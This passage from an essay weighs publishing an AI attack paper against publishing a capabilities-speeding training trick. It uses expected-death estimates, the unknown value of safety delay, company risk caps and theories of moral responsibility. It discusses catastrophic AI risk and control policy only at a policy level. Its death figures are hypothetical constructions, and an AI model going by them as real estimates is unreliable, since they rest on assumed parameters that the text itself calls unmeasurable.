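After the subtraction, the effect of the lost day is smaller than 40 deaths only if *v* is between 0.00636 and 0.00639 points. Above that range, the danger of earlier AI is larger than the harm from misuse, and below it, the benefit of earlier AI is larger. The team could therefore be nearly certain that the attack paper matters less than the other paper, even if they knew almost nothing about *v*.

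If *v* is 0.1 points, moving the whole field forward by 14 seconds outweighs the attack. Repairing the coffee machine at a leading AI company would then be worse than publishing the finding that enables the attack, if the repair moved the field forward by that much. Most people would take this as a sign that the method is flawed.

Only an enormous misuse risk is comparable to the harm from the lost day. Suppose a finding added 1 in 10,000 to the annual chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 100 million people, again for four years. The resulting 40,000 expected deaths would exceed the net expected deaths from the lost day at the low end of the forum's range, but would be far fewer than at the high end.

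A defender of the method can reply that our intuitions are wrong. Douglas lists scope insensitivity, the tendency to underestimate harms to large numbers of people, among the biases that distort such judgements. Nobody feels the difference between 40 deaths and 267,000 in proportion to its size. If a month is worth 0.1 points, then a day does matter that much, even if the consequences sound odd.

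Safety work doesn't advance in equal daily steps. An extra day will usually change nothing, but occasionally it will let an evaluation finish before a dangerous release. The 267,000 is therefore an average over many cases with no effect and a few with a huge one. A team that can't tell which days matter should still use that average, so the unevenness doesn't reduce the expected casualties.

The 40 deaths matter more to people who doubt that AI will change much. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that doubts about existential risk from AI affect the relative priority of immediate and distant harms. But doubting the danger isn't enough to make the 40 deaths the largest consideration here, because someone who thinks AI is perfectly safe and would prevent a tenth of all deaths still has 17,000 lives to weigh against them. The misuse matters most only if AI would prevent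 fewer than one death in 4,250 and a month of delay would lower existential risk by less than about one in seven million.

### A number nobody can measure

Neither side can settle the value of *v* with data. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, writes that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes, and it's hard to see how anyone could measure it reliably in advance. A catastrophe that ends human control can happen at most once, so there will never be enough cases to estimate a difference of one chance in 16,000.

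Even the sign of *v* is in dispute, because of unused chips and longer exposure to dangerous systems. Suppose a team thinks there is a 60% chance that a month's delay lowers the risk by 0.02 points and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by 0.01. The average reduction is 0.6 × 0.02 − 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.008 points, so the team should withhold. If it instead gives each possibility 50%, the average is 0.005 points, and it should publish. The recommendation changes when the team's confidence that delay lowers the risk crosses about 55%, and no one can defend a distinction between 50% and 60%.

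Douglas accepts that probabilities and values are often too uncertain for the calculation to be reliable, but suggests making it anyway and treating the result as an imperfect indicator. A scientist might then reject the option with the higher expected value because its outcomes are less certain. Here, this would favour acting on the 40 deaths, since the chain from a published attack to its victims is easier to examine than *v*. Bostrom similarly advises readers of his timing paper not to fixate on its specific numbers.

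The person doing the calculation may also be biased. Douglas mentions a tendency to judge outcomes by how they affect oneself. An AI company would find it convenient to believe that *v* is below the break-even point, because then its own progress saves lives. A safety researcher who has spent years warning about AI has reasons to believe the opposite. Stephen Casper, whose opinion appears in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, thinks risky projects should go to people who have given up any share in the potential profits. This would help with the company's bias but not the safety researcher's.

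Careful estimates also take time and expertise. Douglas suggests that scientists could follow simple rules and calculate only in hard cases. One example is to ignore the risk unless misuse is a clear and present danger. This rule would spare most researchers a lot of work, but it would also let through every acceleration hazard, because findings like the training trick can do harm without being misused. Nanda, in the same forum post, thinks worrying about indirect acceleration at all is too hard and too paralysing. He would still ask whether a result directly helps people trying to make models more capable, which the training trick does.

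Despite these problems, the comparison helps reviewers find out what they disagree about. Two reviewers who disagree about a new architecture can work out whether they differ over the number of days it saves, the value of a month or the benefits of earlier AI. Testing the architecture can tell them more about the days saved, but it won't help them agree on the value of a month.

### Separate limits

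A team could set a separate limit for each harm, which would avoid the need for an exchange rate between them. It might withhold any finding that adds more than one expected death from misuse or brings advanced AI forward by more than 30 days. Under these limits, it would withhold the attack and publish the one-day improvement. Security experts could estimate the deaths from misuse and machine-learning engineers could estimate the days of acceleration, and neither group would need to know *v*.

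But choosing the limits implies an exchange rate between the two harms. If *v* is 0.1 points, 30 days of acceleration causes 8 million expected deaths, before counting its benefits, so these limits treat one misuse death as seriously as 8 million deaths from acceleration. The team can defend this only if it thinks that *v* is much smaller, that estimates of it are much less reliable, or that misuse deaths count for more.

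The AI Futures Project has proposed a limit of this sort for companies. According to Gan's paper on risk ceilings, outside assessors would cap the existential risk that each company may create, for example at 1% a month. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a 1% cap allows each company 80 million expected deaths a month. No government would knowingly license a misuse risk of that size. The cap looks less strange compared with the group's own scenario, in which development at full speed creates a hazard of about 7.7% a month on average. Three companies at the limit would together create less than half as much.

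A cap on risk also requires knowing how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. In Gan's scenario, if no safety research had been done, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous for a ceiling close to 1% a month. Companies would have to halve the danger almost six times, which would take at least 17.2 months even if they used every chip for safety research. Takeoff may last 30 months if regulators allow a year's delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

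A limit in days, or in saved computing power, is easier to apply because a team can compare models trained with and without its method. Its main weakness is that small findings add up, so ten training tricks could each stay under a 30-day limit but together far exceed it. A yearly budget for each company would be better, though companies would then have a reason to understate their savings and to publish their most useful methods early in the year.

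### Victims one can name

Some people would give the deaths from the attack more weight because someone could later name the victims and trace their deaths to the paper. If *v* is 0.1 points, each of these deaths would have to count for more than 6,200 ordinary expected deaths to make the attack worse than the earlier arrival of advanced AI, and very few moral views support a weight that large.

The contrast between 40 deaths and an abstract risk is also weaker than it looks, because the 40 deaths are an average over possible outcomes. Publishing the attack adds roughly a 1 in 2,500 chance of 100,000 deaths. Publishing the one-day finding adds a 1 in 30,000 chance of 8 billion deaths, if *v* is 0.1 points. Most likely, neither paper would cause any deaths, but both teams would be risking the lives of people they can't yet identify.

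A better argument for the extra weight is that people can learn from traceable harm. If criminals use a published method, investigators can find out how, and the next team can make a better decision. Nobody will be able to show that a particular paper's missing day caused or prevented a catastrophe. A field that counts only deaths it can trace will at least correct some of its mistakes, while one that relies on guesses about *v* may never discover that it was wrong. This justifies preferring the better-supported estimate, whichever side the traceable harm is on.

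Risk aversion has the opposite effect. Douglas describes a finding with a 50% chance of doing good worth 100 and a separate 50% chance of doing harm worth 100. Its expected value is zero, but a risk-averse person would not publish it because it has a one-in-four chance of doing harm without any good. Someone with this attitude might count a catastrophe that kills everyone as twice as bad as the same number of separate deaths. That would halve the break-even point to 0.0032 and make the attack look even less important by comparison.

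### Helping a wrongdoer and adding to a risk

Expected-value reasoning also leaves out how the researcher is connected to the harm. Douglas describes some moral theories that discount misuse because the scientist only allows the harm, foresees it without intending it, and isn't mainly responsible for it. If a terrorist uses a published attack, the terrorist is the murderer and the scientist is at most an accomplice. On this view the 40 deaths count for less, although the argument from traceable victims gives them more weight.

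The first two discounts apply to the training trick too, since its authors want better models and don't want a catastrophe. The third doesn't apply in the same way. The catastrophe also depends on engineers who adopt the trick, executives who approve the training run, investors who pay for it and officials who don't stop it, and perhaps none of them breaks a law. If each of them can shift responsibility to someone else, nobody is responsible for the larger of the two harms.

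A single contribution can matter even if it is one among thousands. During the argument about the forum guess, a commenter correctly pointed out that almost no individual accounts for even 0.1% of the differences in AI capabilities, but small contributions add up. If the norms' effect of 0.1 to 1 percentage points came equally from 10,000 papers, each paper's share would be 800 to 8,000 expected deaths, before subtracting any benefits.

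Another commenter argued that researchers who don't set out to improve capabilities needn't worry about doing so by accident, because real improvements are hard to find even for people who try. Someone replied that nuclear physicists weren't trying to build weapons when they studied fission. Both points are relevant to interpretability research but not to the training trick, which was meant to improve capabilities.

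Ordinary standards of care offer some guidance. Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?* argues that scientists are responsible for some effects they don't intend. Failing to think about a plausible effect is negligent, and recognising the effect but doing nothing is reckless. By this standard, a team that publishes the attack without warning anyone is reckless. The team with the training trick should at least estimate how many days the trick saves. It is unclear what else that team should do, because there is no patch to wait for and no bank to warn.

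Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) warns against dividing uses of research into good and bad, since harm can also be diffuse or unintended. Digital contact tracing, one of its examples, was meant to protect public health but raised worries about long-term surveillance. Acceleration is a more extreme case because the harm might come from everyone using a finding as intended.

Researchers could also leave others, such as a regulator, to weigh the dangers, and follow the rules they set. Douglas (2014) calls this kind of argument a division of moral labour and finds it the most promising defence of scientists who disregard how others use their work. But he thinks it supports only a very weak version of that attitude, with little practical importance for dual-use research.

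Publishing a finding and leaving others to manage its risks also works only if someone manages them. Police, banks and companies that screen DNA orders already do some of this for misuse, but hardly anyone does it for acceleration. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and outside audits, but Gan points out that it sets no limit on speed. A researcher who publishes the training trick may mean to leave the pace of AI to the authorities, but for now the companies that will use the trick set that pace.
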